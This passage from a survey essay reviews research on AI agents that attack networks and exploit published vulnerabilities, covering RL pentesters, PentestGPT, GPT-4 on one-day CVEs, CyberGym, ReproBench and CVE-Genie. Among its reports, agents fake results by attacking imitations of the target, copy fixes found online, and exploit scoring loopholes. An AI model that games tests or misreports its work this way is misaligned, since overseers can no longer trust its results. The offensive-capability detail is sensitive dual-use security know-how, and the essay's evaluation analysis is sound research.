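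After two minutes of training, all three versions of Q-learning found nearly optimal routes through networks of this size, partly because the task was easy. An agent that chose at random also reached both sensitive machines within the limit of 500 moves in 97% of attempts on the simplest network and 40% on the hardest, though it used many more moves. When Schwartz enlarged the network to 43 machines and kept the two-minute training limit, two of the three versions did worse than random choice. Unlike an outside attacker, all the agents knew the layout of the network in advance.

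The simulator used public vulnerability data only to set exploits' chances of success, which Schwartz based on the CVSS attack-complexity ratings of the ten most common exploits of 2017. As written, the thesis gives low-complexity attacks a 20% chance and high-complexity attacks an 80% chance. This is backwards, because low complexity means an easy attack. The reversal hardly affects comparisons of learning methods, but it would matter to anyone who wanted the simulator to resemble real networks.

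### Why an agent learns to scan first

An agent's rewards shape how it learns to attack. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave their agent 1,000 points for breaking into a machine with the right exploit and 100 for finding useful information about it, and deducted 10 for a wrong or illogical action. They based these numbers on experts' subjective estimates.

Suppose that an agent with these rewards has ten exploits, of which exactly one works, and a discount of 0.9. If a scan identifies the right exploit, an agent that scans first gets 100 points at once and 1,000 points one step later:

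100 + 0.9 × 1000 = 1000

Now take an agent that guesses at random until it succeeds. Call its expected total V. It has a one-in-ten chance of 1,000 points. Otherwise it loses 10 points and faces the same problem again one step later:

V = 0.1 × 1000 + 0.9 × (−10 + 0.9 × V)

The first 0.9 in that line is the chance of a wrong guess and the second is the discount. Solving for V gives 91 / 0.19, or about 479, so scanning is worth roughly twice as much. For an agent that remembers its failed guesses and never repeats one, the value rises to about 616, which is still well below the value of scanning.

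Scanning's advantage over guessing grows with the number of exploits in the archive. With 1,000 exploits, guessing has an expected value of about −89, because the agent accumulates penalties before it receives the discounted reward for success. With only two, guessing without repeats is worth 945, and scanning is worth more only because it earns 100 points for information. Without that bonus, scanning would be worth 900, and the agent would learn to skip it. These figures assume that the scan shows which exploit will work, which a scan of version numbers would not do for the vsftpd backdoor.

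### GAIL-PT on Metasploitable 2

Some researchers trained agents on real software instead of in a simulator, using Metasploit for the attacks. *GAIL-PT* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2022) used Metasploitable 2. Its agent received a service's name, operating system, product version, network protocol and type of exploit module, then chose one of Metasploit's 593 payloads. A payload is the code that an exploit delivers to the target, for example to open a shell. The agent earned 100 points for full control of the machine and 1 point for access without full control, and lost 1 point for a failure.

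An agent choosing among 593 options, few of which work, fails for a long time before it learns anything. Chen and colleagues therefore gave their agent examples to imitate. They recorded the situation and the choice whenever an already trained agent took full control of a machine, and collected 57,296 such pairs in what they call an expert knowledge base. A second neural network learned to tell the recorded choices from the new agent's own, and the new agent received a higher reward when the network could not tell them apart. This is an early case of researchers using a record of successful attacks to train a new attack agent.

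During 200,000 rounds of training, one version of GAIL-PT took full control 46.5% more often than DeepExploit, an older tool that also learns to operate Metasploit. It also needed 55.7% less time to exploit all 11 of the machine's service types for which Metasploit had a working attack. A second version had 75.7% more successes than DeepExploit but took twice as long to train as the first.

These figures show faster learning on one machine. Chen and colleagues collected the examples, trained the agent and measured its success on the same copy of Metasploitable 2, whose services never change. An agent could do well there by memorising which payload goes with which service. The agent also never had to write an exploit, because it chose from those that people had already written and added to Metasploit.

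### Small changes that defeated trained agents

Zhou and colleagues measured how well this skill transfers to altered targets. They took 20 flaws from Vulhub, an open collection of containers that each reproduce a known vulnerability. Their agents could run real scanning tools and launch Metasploit exploits. All the agents learned to break in, though more slowly when the number of available actions rose from 100 to 1,000. The researchers then made three altered copies of each target that kept the same flaw. In these copies, the software might use a different port, run on another version of the operating system or run alongside unrelated services.

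An agent trained by a standard method succeeded on 44% of the altered copies, and April, an earlier system from the same group, on 14%. Both still did well on the original machines. They had learned to respond to incidental details of the scan, and when those details changed, they often failed to identify a flaw they had exploited many times.

Zhou and colleagues addressed this problem by varying the details during training. They saved the scan results from each original target, gave them to a language model with the flaw's description from the National Vulnerability Database, and asked for plausible results from other machines with the same flaw. Human experts checked the output, and the agent trained on these invented machines with a method that rewards quick adaptation to new cases. With three invented variants per flaw, the agent succeeded on 83% of the altered copies. Five variants raised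 this to 92%, and eight brought no further gain.

A vulnerability record can therefore help train an attacker even if nobody builds more real machines. But Zhou and colleagues chose flaws that had reliable exploits, and most of the flaws let an attacker run commands remotely. A different flaw still required new training, though experience with one flaw shortened the training on another by about 40%, from 4,045 seconds to 2,429.

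Agents that attacked whole networks had the same weakness. In *Towards Autonomous Cyber Operation Agents* (2023), Li, El Rami and colleagues at Canada's defence research agency ran real attack tools on an emulated network and built a simulator from the recorded results. The simulator cut training from days or weeks to less than an hour. But an agent could fail if it discovered the machines in a different order, found one more or one fewer, or if the network was divided differently. In many of these cases, the attack it had learned would still have worked.

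The cause was the format of the agent's input, a table with one row per machine in order of discovery. The agent had learned to respond to particular values in particular rows. Li and colleagues tried removing everything specific to a machine, so that the agent received only the kinds of attack that had become possible. That made it less sensitive to the layout, but it could no longer pick one target and approach it quietly, and instead sent each attack to every machine it could.

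In *Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Penetration Testing*, Becker, Reti and colleagues (2024) extended Schwartz's simulator and trained more than 4,000 agents on many rearrangements of three small networks. Of the three learning methods they tested, only one coped with arrangements it had not seen in training. One of their simulated machines runs vsftpd 2.3.4. They say its flaw has no CVE number because it was a planted backdoor, but it has had one since 2011. The mistake did no harm because the simulation doesn't require anyone to look up the CVE record.

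### PentestGPT and the people at the keyboard

A language model starts with advantages that the reinforcement-learning agents lacked. Its training data include manuals for attack tools, security reports and solutions to practice machines. It also reads scan output as text, so it can recognise a service by name even on an unusual port. Later systems have surpassed all the early results from both kinds of agent, but the language-model experiments of 2023 and 2024 changed what researchers thought they needed to measure.

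*PentestGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard on 13 practice machines from Hack The Box and VulnHub. It divided the known solutions into 182 sub-tasks, such as scanning ports or cracking a password, so that a model would get credit for partial progress. The models could only write text, so certified penetration testers carried out their instructions, even obviously wrong ones, and reported the results.

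| Model | Easy machines solved (of 7) | Medium (of 4) | Hard (of 2) | Sub-tasks completed (of 182) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 95 |
| Bard | 2 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 42 |

Six of the sub-tasks required a known exploit, and GPT-4 completed three of them. The models also proposed 81 attacks on known vulnerabilities that were irrelevant to the solution, and 235 attempts to guess passwords by brute force. They failed most often because they lost context. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the results of early scans were no longer available to it as the session grew. The models also tended to follow up the most recent finding and neglect openings they had found earlier.

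PentestGPT, the system that Deng and colleagues built in response, splits the work among three sessions of the same model. The first keeps an outline of the whole attack, marks each task as done, failed or still to do, and chooses the next one. The second turns that task into exact commands. The third condenses long output from tools and web pages. After each update, the system checks that only the lowest level of the outline has changed, so that a model error cannot alter the rest of the plan unnoticed.

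Deng and colleagues report that PentestGPT completed 58.6% more sub-tasks than GPT-4 alone. They also report that it completed 228.6% more than GPT-3.5, but combined with the counts in the table, that figure implies a gain over GPT-4 closer to 45%. Either gain is substantial. In a further test, PentestGPT solved four of ten active machines on Hack The Box for $131.50 in model fees. This is better evidence than the 13-machine test because solutions to active machines are harder to find online.

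It is hard to say how much of the success was due to the people involved. During the tests of the bare models, the experts corrected commands that were valid only for an older version of a tool, and they used their own knowledge to operate graphical programs. PentestGPT also lets its user edit the outline. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) objects that the system depends heavily on human participation, for instance to realise that a firewall is making a tool fail. A beginner using PentestGPT might therefore do much worse than the published scores.

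Other researchers removed the human go-between. *PentestAgent* (2024) describes a group of cooperating agents that look up attack techniques in outside documents and run the tools with little human help, on targets from Vulhub and Hack The Box. *AutoPenBench* (2024) introduced an open set of 33 vulnerable systems, some built as simple exercises and others with real published flaws. One kind of agent solved 21% of the tasks alone and 64% with a person's help. Its results also varied between runs, which is a serious fault in a security test because the agent may miss a flaw in one run that it would find in another.

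An elaborate program around the model did not always help much. In *AutoPentest*, Henke (2025) built an agent on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and compared it with a person using the same model through the ChatGPT website. On three Hack The Box machines, both completed between 15% and 25% of the sub-tasks, with the agent slightly ahead. The agent's experiments cost $96.20, compared with $20 for a month's ChatGPT subscription. Progress since then has been quick. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) lists a system that completed nearly 80% of sub-tasks and beat the AutoPenBench agents.

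### GPT-4 and fifteen known flaws

Practice machines test many skills at once, and exploiting the flaw is only one of them. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) isolated the step of turning a public record into a working attack. They gave an agent a running copy of vulnerable software and the description from its CVE record, and observed whether it could break in.

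They assembled 15 flaws in open-source software, most of them in web applications. The rest included one in software that runs containers and others in Python packages. Fourteen of the 15 came from CVE records, two of them from the same record. The other came from a 2017 research paper about attacks that send many simultaneous requests to a shop's database. Eight of the flaws were rated high or critical in severity.

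The agent was a 91-line program that let the model alternate between reasoning and acting, and gave it a web browser, a terminal, web search, a file editor and a way to run code. A prompt of about a page instructed the model to be creative, try different approaches and not give up. The agent had five attempts at each flaw, and the researchers judged by hand whether each one succeeded.

| Test | Number of flaws | Exploited at least once in five attempts |
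|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the CVE description | 15 | 13 (87%) |
| The same, only flaws published after GPT-4's training data ended | 11 | 9 (82%) |
| GPT-4 without the description | 15 | 1 (7%) |
| GPT-3.5 and eight open models, with the description | 15 | 0 |

The 87% success rate counts a flaw as exploited if any of five attempts worked, which is reasonable for an attacker who can retry unnoticed but not for one with a single chance. A single attempt by GPT-4 succeeded 40% of the time. GPT-4 failed to exploit two of the flaws. In one case, the agent could not navigate a website whose menus depended on scripts. In the other, the detailed description was in Chinese and the prompt was in English, which may have confused the model.

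The drop from 13 flaws to one is the most informative result. Without the description, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in a third of the cases but exploited only one of those five. It usually chose one type of attack and kept trying variations of it, without going back to consider another type. The description told it where to look and what kind of mistake to expect. For this agent, a few sentences of public text accounted for most of its successes. This is a far more direct effect of publication than the honeypot studies of the early 2000s could detect.

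Fifteen flaws is a small sample. If they were a random selection, the 13 successes with the description would be consistent with a true rate of about 62% to 96%, and the one success without it with a rate of up to about 30%. These ranges do not overlap, so chance does not explain the difference the description made, but the exact figure of 87% deserves little weight.

Fang and colleagues also left out closed-source software, which they could not install, and flaws they could not reproduce, sometimes because a component was missing or a container was broken, and sometimes because the CVE description was too vague. This is a sensible way to build a test, but it favours flaws with clear records and software that is easy to run. An agent working through the whole database would meet many entries with vaguer records or software that is harder to run.

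Another objection is that the agent could search the web and may have found published attack code for some of the flaws. If GPT-4 adapted a finished exploit, the experiment showed that it can follow instructions, which takes much less skill than working out an attack from a description. Fang and colleagues do not report which attempts, if any, used published code. The 11 newer flaws reduce the risk that the model remembered the answers from its training data, but they do not rule out that it found exploits online. Either kind of success would matter to the owner of an unpatched server, but only working out an attack from a description would show that the agent can act before someone else has published an exploit.

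The comparison with older tools is weak. Fang and colleagues report that two open-source security tools, ZAP and Metasploit, found or exploited none of the flaws, but they could not run the tools on several of the flaws, such as those in Python packages. Metasploit can also be expected to fail when nobody has written a module for the flaw. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites the result as showing that the agent outperformed commercial scanners, which the experiment did not include.

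Outsiders could not easily check the work because the researchers did not publish their prompt. OpenAI had asked them not to release it after seeing their findings, so they offered it on request instead. The prompt may have mattered a great deal. Fang and colleagues suggest it was the main reason their agents did better than those in another laboratory's tests. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) notes that in the group's earlier study of website hacking, performance fell dramatically when the agent had no detailed prompt or no documents to consult. Withholding the tested prompt kept it from attackers, at least for a while, but it also meant other researchers could not tell how much of the 87% came from GPT-4 and how much from the prompt's page of expert advice.

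Fang and colleagues also estimated the cost. Each attempt with GPT-4 cost $3.52, or $8.80 per working exploit at a success rate of 40%. They compared this with $25 for a human expert who earns $50 an hour and needs 30 minutes. The human figure is an assumption, since no people took part, and the $8.80 excludes the labour of installing the software and judging the results. If 30 minutes is about right for these 15 flaws, GPT-4 had automated work that takes people far less time than the exploits in the RAND data, which took professionals a median of 22 days to develop.

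## 2025 and 2026: tests built from real vulnerabilities

Fang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on only 15 flaws and judged each break-in by hand. Capture-the-flag puzzles offered more tasks and could be checked automatically. NYU CTF Bench has 200 tasks, and Cybench, a widely used set from professional competitions, has 40. But most of the flaws in these puzzles are invented, and the programs are small. In a real project, the flaw may be in a few lines among hundreds of thousands, and nobody has designed a route to it. Starting in 2025, several groups therefore built tests from flaws found in software in actual use.

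### Web applications and bug bounties

CVE-Bench (2025) consists of 40 web applications with known flaws. An attack passes if it achieves any of eight outcomes, such as reading protected files or gaining higher privileges. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence on Anthropic's Claude Mythos models, notes that OpenAI runs 34 of the 40 without giving its models the source code or a description of the flaw. OpenAI's scores therefore depend on both finding a flaw and exploiting it, and are weak evidence of how well a model can turn a public vulnerability record into an attack.

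Such tests take a lot of labour to build. *CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites expert reports that reproducing a single CVE takes 5 to 24 hours of work.

Zhang, Ji and colleagues, in *BountyBench*, used flaws for which somebody had already paid. A bug bounty is a reward that a software project offers to people who report its flaws. The 40 bounties in the test ranged from $10 to $30,485 and came from 25 open-source systems. Each system supports three kinds of task:

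- **Detect:** the agent receives the running system and its code, and looks for any flaw.
- **Exploit:** the agent also receives details of one flaw, and has to write an exploit that works on the current version and fails on the patched one.
- **Patch:** the agent has to change the code so that a known exploit fails while the system's ordinary checks still pass.

One of the systems is Lunary, a platform for AI developers, which let a logged-in user delete another user's project. The deletion doesn't crash anything, so the evaluator checks the database to see whether the project is gone. Each new kind of flaw may need its own check, which is one reason the test has only 40 flaws.

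OpenAI's Codex CLI patched 90% of the flaws but exploited only 32.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Code patched 87.5% and exploited 57.5%. The researchers' own agents were more balanced, exploiting 40% to 67.5% and patching 45% to 60%. These results are weak evidence that defence is easier for agents than attack, because a patch passes if it stops the exploit the evaluator tries. A narrow fix could pass and leave the flaw open to a slightly different input. Codex CLI and Claude Code are also products for editing code, which is most of what patching involves.

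### CyberGym and its differential check

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) avoided most of the manual work by starting from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that has fuzzed open-source software since 2016 and found more than 13,000 flaws. For each flaw, OSS-Fuzz saves an input that triggers it, then retests the project every day until that input stops working. The researchers searched the code changes made in the day before the input stopped working for the one that fixed the flaw. This gave them the code from just before and just after the fix, the fix itself and an input that triggers the flaw. GPT-4.1 turned the developers' note on the fix into a short description, and the researchers discarded flaws with uninformative notes.

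The result was 1,507 flaws from 188 projects, all of which became public between January 2017 and April 2025. In a typical task, the agent gets a 24-word description of the flaw and about 387,000 lines of code. It must write an input, often a malformed file, that makes the program crash. This input is a proof of concept, which an attacker would still have to turn into an exploit.

All the flaws in CyberGym are memory errors in programs written mainly in C and C++. Wang and colleagues compiled the programs with sanitizers, extra checks that stop a program and print a report when it misuses memory. A missing permission check like Lunary's would not set off a sanitizer, so CyberGym includes no flaws of that kind.

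The agent can receive four amounts of information. Wang and colleagues measured the effect with GPT-4.1:

| Level | What the agent receives | Flaws reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The unpatched code | 3.5% |
| 1 | The same, plus the description | 9.4% |
| 2 | The same, plus a crash report that shows where the program failed | 13.1% |
| 3 | The same, plus the patch and the patched code | 17.1% |

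Level 1, the main test, puts the agent in roughly the position of someone who has read a CVE record, and level 3 in roughly that of an attacker during the patch gap. The description nearly tripled the success rate, and adding the patch to the crash report raised it by another four points. Arora and colleagues had inferred from honeypot traffic that attackers learn from patches, and this controlled comparison shows the same effect. Even with the patch, GPT-4.1 still failed on five out of six flaws.

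CyberGym scores an input x with a differential check on two builds, or compiled copies, of the program:

V(x) = 1 if x crashes the unpatched build and does not crash the patched build; otherwise V(x) = 0.

To see why the second half matters, suppose an image viewer crashed on oversized colour tables until its developers fixed the flaw. It also crashes on very long captions, which nobody has noticed. The agent's task is to reproduce the colour-table flaw.

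| Input | Unpatched build | Patched build | V(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image with an oversized colour table | Crash | No crash | 1 |
| Image with a very long caption | Crash | Crash | 0 |
| Ordinary image | No crash | No crash | 0 |

If the evaluator ran only the unpatched build, the caption would pass, and the agent would get credit for reproducing a flaw it had not triggered. This was common in Wang and colleagues' experiments, where 759 of the agents' inputs also crashed the patched build. Of these, 35 still crashed the newest version of the software and led the researchers to nine previously unknown flaws. The researchers also found 18 cases in which the developers' original patch had not fully fixed the flaw, and replaced the patched builds in those tasks with later ones.

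### From a fifth to more than four fifths

When CyberGym came out in June 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest score of any single model on the full test, at 17.9%. GPT-5 later scored 22.0% on a random sample of 300 tasks with extended reasoning and 7.7% without it. Most successes came on flaws that need only a tiny input. Claude Sonnet 4 reproduced 55% of the flaws that OSS-Fuzz triggered with fewer than ten bytes, but only 10% to 15% of those that took more than 100.

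Different agents also succeeded on different flaws. Wang and colleagues ran four agent programs on GPT-4.1. Each succeeded on 7% to 9% of the flaws, but at least one of the four succeeded on 18.4%. An attacker can run all four and needs only one to work, so a single agent's score understates the danger.

Scores rose quickly with later models. Anthropic reported 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 and, in April 2026, 83.1% for Claude Mythos Preview. By August, several companies claimed more than 90%, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security company depthfirst. In November, Ding and Wu's *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) presented a complete run in which GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored 85.3%. A capability that had seemed exceptional in April was thus available from a developer in another country about seven months later.

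These scores are not strictly comparable. Wang and colleagues stopped their agents after 100 steps. Ding and Wu gave GLM-5.3 up to four hours per flaw, with no limit on steps, and let it try any number of inputs on the unpatched build. Some of the rise may therefore come from more computation per task, but that makes no difference to an attacker who can pay for the longer run.

Four hours is also close to the time a person needs for this work. Wang and colleagues cite a 2018 study as showing that an expert takes about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from public reports, while Luo and colleagues cite the same study for an average of more than ten hours. By either figure, GLM-5.3 took no longer than an expert on most of these flaws, though it started with the software already installed.

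### Saturation and the faults of the test

A test is saturated when the best systems score so close to the achievable maximum that further improvement hardly shows. That maximum can be well below 100% because, as Epoch AI points out, faulty tasks can make a perfect score impossible, or a matter of luck, even for a perfect system. In June 2026 Epoch AI judged CyberGym essentially saturated. It estimated that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague, and suspected a further problem because the instructions do not make it clear that the agent must use the flaw described. Anthropic had reported that frontier models could crash the program in at least 95% of the tasks if any flaw counted.

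Ding and Wu looked for such faults in all 1,507 tasks. They took the flaw in OSS-Fuzz's crash report as the intended one, then checked whether the description, the patch and the two versions of the code agreed with it. A language model assessed every task twice, and experts settled the 107 cases where the two assessments differed. Ding and Wu found an inconsistency in 338 tasks, or 22.4%. In 205 of these, the patched version still contained a flaw that matched the description. In another 110, the description and the patch concerned a different flaw from the one in the crash report.

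Because of these faults, an agent can fail a test it deserved to pass. The developers of rawspeed, a library that reads camera files, added a missing check to the code for red and blue pixels but overlooked the same mistake in the code for green ones. GLM-5.3 found an input that crashed the unpatched version in the right place. The input also crashed the patched version, apparently through the green pixels, so GLM-5.3 scored 0.

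An agent can also pass by accident. In a task on HarfBuzz, a library that arranges text on screen, GLM-5.3 triggered an unrelated flaw in another part of the font code. The patched version also fixed that flaw, so the input scored 1. The differential check shows that a change between the two versions affected how the program handled the input, but it identifies the intended flaw only if no other relevant code changed.

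Ding and Wu estimate that 89 of GLM-5.3's 1,286 passes triggered the wrong flaw, and another ten left too little evidence to tell. Without these 99, its score falls from 85.3% to 78.8%. The lower figure is approximate because a language model made many of the judgements and nobody has validated them independently. Conversely, 20 inputs appear to have triggered the right flaw but failed because they crashed both versions.

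The faults could explain almost half of GLM-5.3's failures. It failed on 221 tasks, and 104 of these were among the 338 inconsistent ones, which make up less than a quarter of the test. The other 117 were tasks in which Ding and Wu found no fault, so some of the test was still hard for this model. For a system that scores above 90%, and so fails on at most 150 tasks, faulty tasks may account for a larger share of the failures. A difference between 90% and 95% could then reflect how well a company has adapted its agent to the quirks of CyberGym, as depthfirst also argues.

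In a parallel from software engineering, the strongest systems fail less than 1% of the time on *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a version of the coding-agent test *SWE-Bench Pro* with repaired tasks. The researchers conclude that small gaps between these systems are not differences in capability, but they still consider the test useful for comparing cheaper models and measuring what each success costs.

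Researchers have responded with broader tests. CyberGym-E2E, from the same Berkeley group as CyberGym, has 920 tasks in which the agent must find a flaw, prove it exists and patch it. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), a proprietary test of finding and patching flaws, had a top score of 80.36% on 5 November 2026. Others, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, require a working exploit, not just a crash.

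### When the agent has to build the target

Agents in CyberGym start with the vulnerable version of the program already compiled and running in a container. Anyone with only a CVE record must first find that version and get it running, and agents have been much worse at this.

*LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tried 20 agents on three flaws, then tested the best three on 80 web CVEs with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The agents received the source code and the CVE description, and had to install the application, find the flaw and trigger it within an hour and a budget of $5. The best combination, the agent program OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4, succeeded on 22.5% of the flaws in three tries.

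The researchers also tested each stage separately, giving the agent correct results from the earlier stages. Agents got between 20% and 38.8% of the applications running, depending on the combination of agent and model. Given a prepared application and the exact line of the flaw, OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 wrote attack code that ran without errors in 70% of cases but triggered the flaw in only 21.3%. The code often lacked a valid login, or the application was not in the state that the attack required.

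Success depended heavily on the type of flaw. OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 reproduced 63% of the flaws in one class that mostly affects JavaScript libraries, which need little installation. It reproduced none of the SQL injections, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query, because the affected applications need a working database and often a login. The agents could not use a browser, which made logging in harder for them than for a person. However, Liu and colleagues excluded projects larger than 30 megabytes, which probably made the test easier than a random selection of CVEs would have been.

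*ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave its agents even less information, only the CVE number. All 30 flaws were in firmware, the software built into devices such as routers and cameras. An agent had to download the right firmware, unpack it, find the vulnerable program, get it running without the device and then trigger the flaw. Five models each tried every flaw three times, for 450 runs. Only eight of the 150 pairs of model and flaw produced a successful attack on the real software in any of the three tries.

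In twelve of the sixteen successful runs, the hardware or the manufacturer's software made the task easier. Six were on a Xiaomi router with the same type of processor as the test computer, and six used a version of MikroTik's router software that runs as a virtual machine. In the other four, all with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, the agent got a program working that was built for a different processor and relied on parts of the device that were missing.

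In 204 runs, or 45.3%, the agent wrote an imitation of the vulnerable program and attacked that instead. The reports were often convincing, with correct attack code and a genuine crash, but the real firmware had never run. He and colleagues gave no credit for this at the last two stages.

Agents built some of the imitations because they lacked persistence. In 14 of 15 runs on one Xiaomi flaw, the agent assumed the firmware was unavailable and built a fake server without trying to download anything. In the remaining run, the agent found the firmware on a public Xiaomi site. The test also included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but none of Anthropic's stronger Mythos models, so the best systems of late 2026 could probably do better.

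A low score on such a test is weak evidence of an agent's skill at exploitation if the agent seldom had a running target. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem with a task meant to test whether an agent can remember a value and use it later. Many runs of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash failed because the model never found the value. A hint about how to connect to the services raised the share of runs that found it from 65.5% to 95.4%. The same hint lowered that share for the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, so an explanation for one model's failures may not hold for its successor.

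### Answers that leak during the test

High scores can also mislead. NIST distinguishes between answers in a model's training data and answers the agent finds during the test. The agent may find a solution on the web, in a file the test's makers forgot to remove, or in the project's version history, which records every change to the code and can include the later fix for the flaw. NIST staff discovered that agents had found a Cybench solution in a configuration file.

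Tests built from public vulnerabilities are especially prone to agents looking up the answer, because the patch and often a walkthrough are online. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used a language model to review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on a coding test. In 57% of them, the agent had found the fix on the web and copied it almost word for word. In another 9%, it had extracted the fix from the version history. These were ordinary programming tasks, but security patches are just as easy to look up.

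Blocking access to the sources lowers scores. NIST reports that when the testing company Scale AI blocked one website that hosts many benchmarks, models' performance fell by about 15%. Agents can also exploit mistakes in the scoring. *CVE-Bench v2.0* describes two fixes for loopholes that had let agents pass without a valid attack, and the agents' success rates dropped afterwards.

Some researchers now take steps before a test to keep agents from finding the answers. Shi, Tsien and colleagues (2026), in *VEX-BENCH*, tested whether agents can tell if a known flaw in a software component really endangers a project that uses it. They deleted the version history and kept the answers outside the agent's container. The agents could search the web, but no website contained the answers, which were experts' judgements. In a test of exploiting or patching a published CVE, agents with web access could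 find the patch because it is public. Ding and Wu therefore switched off web search and web access for their CyberGym run.

### Memory, familiarity and newer flaws

Even with web access switched off, a model may know a fix from its training data, as the security company Endor Labs notes.

Like Fang and colleagues, Wang and colleagues therefore looked separately at flaws published after a model's training data ended. For the four models they checked, they found no statistically significant difference in success rate between newer and older flaws. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 12.5% of the newer flaws and 11.9% of the older ones. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 9.7% on older flaws to 5.6% on newer ones, but it reproduced only eight of the 142 newer flaws, too few to rule out chance. The comparison could have missed a fairly large effect, and it didn't cover later models. CyberGym's newest flaw became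 public in April 2025, so a model trained on more recent data could have seen every patch in the test.

Luo and colleagues made a similar comparison on LiveCVEBench, a collection of 190 recent CVEs that they produced with their system CVE-Factory and intend to keep updating. In this repair test, the agent reads a user's bug report and has to fix the flaw without breaking the program. Every model did worse on flaws published after its release than on earlier ones, except Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one of the agent programs.

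Luo and colleagues mention contamination, where a model has memorised the answers, as a possible explanation. After reading the agents' trajectories, however, they attribute most of the drop to differences in familiarity with the code. A model that has seen a project many times in training can find the relevant code more easily, even if it has never seen the particular fix. Qwen3-Coder, for example, took 6.4 steps on average to make its first successful edit on older flaws and 10.3 on newer ones. GPT-5.1-Codex began editing by step six on an older flaw, but on a newer one it explored for 34 steps and then ran out of time.

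These delays do not show which cause is the main one, because a model that remembered the patch would also go straight to the right file. A better test would use new flaws in old, well-known projects, where models should still do well if familiarity is the main cause, but not if memorised fixes are. The flaws may also have changed, since a tenth of LiveCVEBench concerns AI software, which older tests lack.

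If a model succeeded on older flaws by recalling memorised patches, that would not help it attack a newly published flaw, which is too recent to be in its training data. Familiarity with the project's code would still help, and a model is likely to be most familiar with the most widely used open-source projects. Earlier successes may therefore still indicate some ability to attack new flaws, even if scores fall on newer ones.

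The agent program that runs the model can affect the result as much as the age of the flaw. Claude Opus 4.5 fixed 42.3% of the LiveCVEBench flaws in one agent program and 27.8% in another. Luo and colleagues attribute the gap to the programs' built-in instructions, because models that were not explicitly told to test their fixes overestimated how well the fixes worked and stopped too early.

### Targets that nobody defends

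Practice targets also usually lack active defenders. An agent in CyberGym can crash the program hundreds of times and read a detailed report after each attempt. On a company's server, repeated crashes would interrupt the service and might alert the staff, who could block the attacker or install the patch. These tests do not lower an agent's score for attracting attention.

How much this inflates a score depends on whether the attacker can practise on a copy of the target. Anyone can download an open-source image viewer, test a malicious file on it in private until the file works, and send the victim only that version. Defenders see none of the failed attempts, so CyberGym's lack of monitoring is fairly realistic for this kind of flaw. But an outsider has no copy of a company's internal network. The attacker also has no practice copy of a device if they cannot get its firmware running, as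 in most of the ReproBench runs. They could buy the device, or try the attack on the victim's and risk discovery with every mistake.

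## 2025 and 2026: turning vulnerability records into training environments

A few hundred environments can be enough for a test, but training a model benefits from thousands. The experts took 5 to 24 hours per CVE, so rebuilding a thousand flaws at that rate would take one person three to thirteen years of full-time work.

An earlier project, ARVO, had automated this work for only one kind of flaw, reproducing more than 6,100 of the memory errors found by OSS-Fuzz. Ordinary CVE records lack the triggering input that OSS-Fuzz saves, and they seldom include instructions for installing the affected version.

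### CVE-Genie

*From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) presented CVE-Genie, the first system to attempt every step from a CVE record to a verified exploit across many programming languages and types of flaw. It divides the work among several language-model agents, which collect the source code, patch and security advisory, install the affected version, write an exploit and finally write a verifier. The verifier runs the exploit and prints a secret string only if the attack had the right effect.

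Automatically generated verifiers could ease the shortage of checks that had kept BountyBench small. One of the flaws CVE-Genie reproduced, again in Lunary, let unauthorized users delete data. CVE-Genie's verifier for it adds a dataset, runs the exploit and checks whether the dataset is gone from the database.

Ullah and colleagues ran CVE-Genie up to three times on each of 841 CVEs published between June 2024 and May 2025, all in software with public source code. It reproduced 428 of them, or 51%, at an average cost of $2.77 per CVE. It succeeded on 73% of the flaws in software libraries, 45% of those in web applications and 18% of those in desktop programs. Its agents could type commands but not operate a graphical interface.

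The advisories for 231 of the 428 flaws contained no proof of concept, so CVE-Genie had to work out the attack itself. It is unclear how much a published proof of concept would have helped, because the figures conflict. The overall totals imply a success rate of about 56% without one and 46% with one, but the breakdown of the 25 most common flaw types shows 43% without and 56% with.

A smaller experiment by Ullah and colleagues tested how much the other public information helps. They took 15 flaws that CVE-Genie reproduced reliably and removed parts of each record. With up to three runs per flaw, CVE-Genie still reproduced 11 without the advisory, 10 without the patch and 9 from the CVE description alone. These were easy cases, so the description alone would probably be enough for a smaller share of all flaws.

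One of the 15 was in sqlparse, a Python library that crashes on deeply nested input. Without the advisory, CVE-Genie spent nine minutes and $0.67 on it, having learned what to send from a test that the developers published with their patch. With only the description, it needed two runs, 20 minutes and $4.50.

The agents also sometimes cheated when installation failed, by writing a simplified imitation of the software and attacking that, as later agents did in ReproBench. CVE-Genie therefore uses separate agents, called critics, to check the record of each stage for such shortcuts. Removing the critics cut genuine reproductions from 15 to 8 and increased false ones by 47%. But telling an agent that it had built an imitation seldom helped. In trials, the problem persisted after five rounds of feedback.

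### The six stages of CVE-Factory

CVE-Genie's output was a working exploit and a verifier. Luo and colleagues wanted complete tasks that a model could practise on, including a description, an environment, tests and a fix. Their system, CVE-Factory, produces these in six stages:

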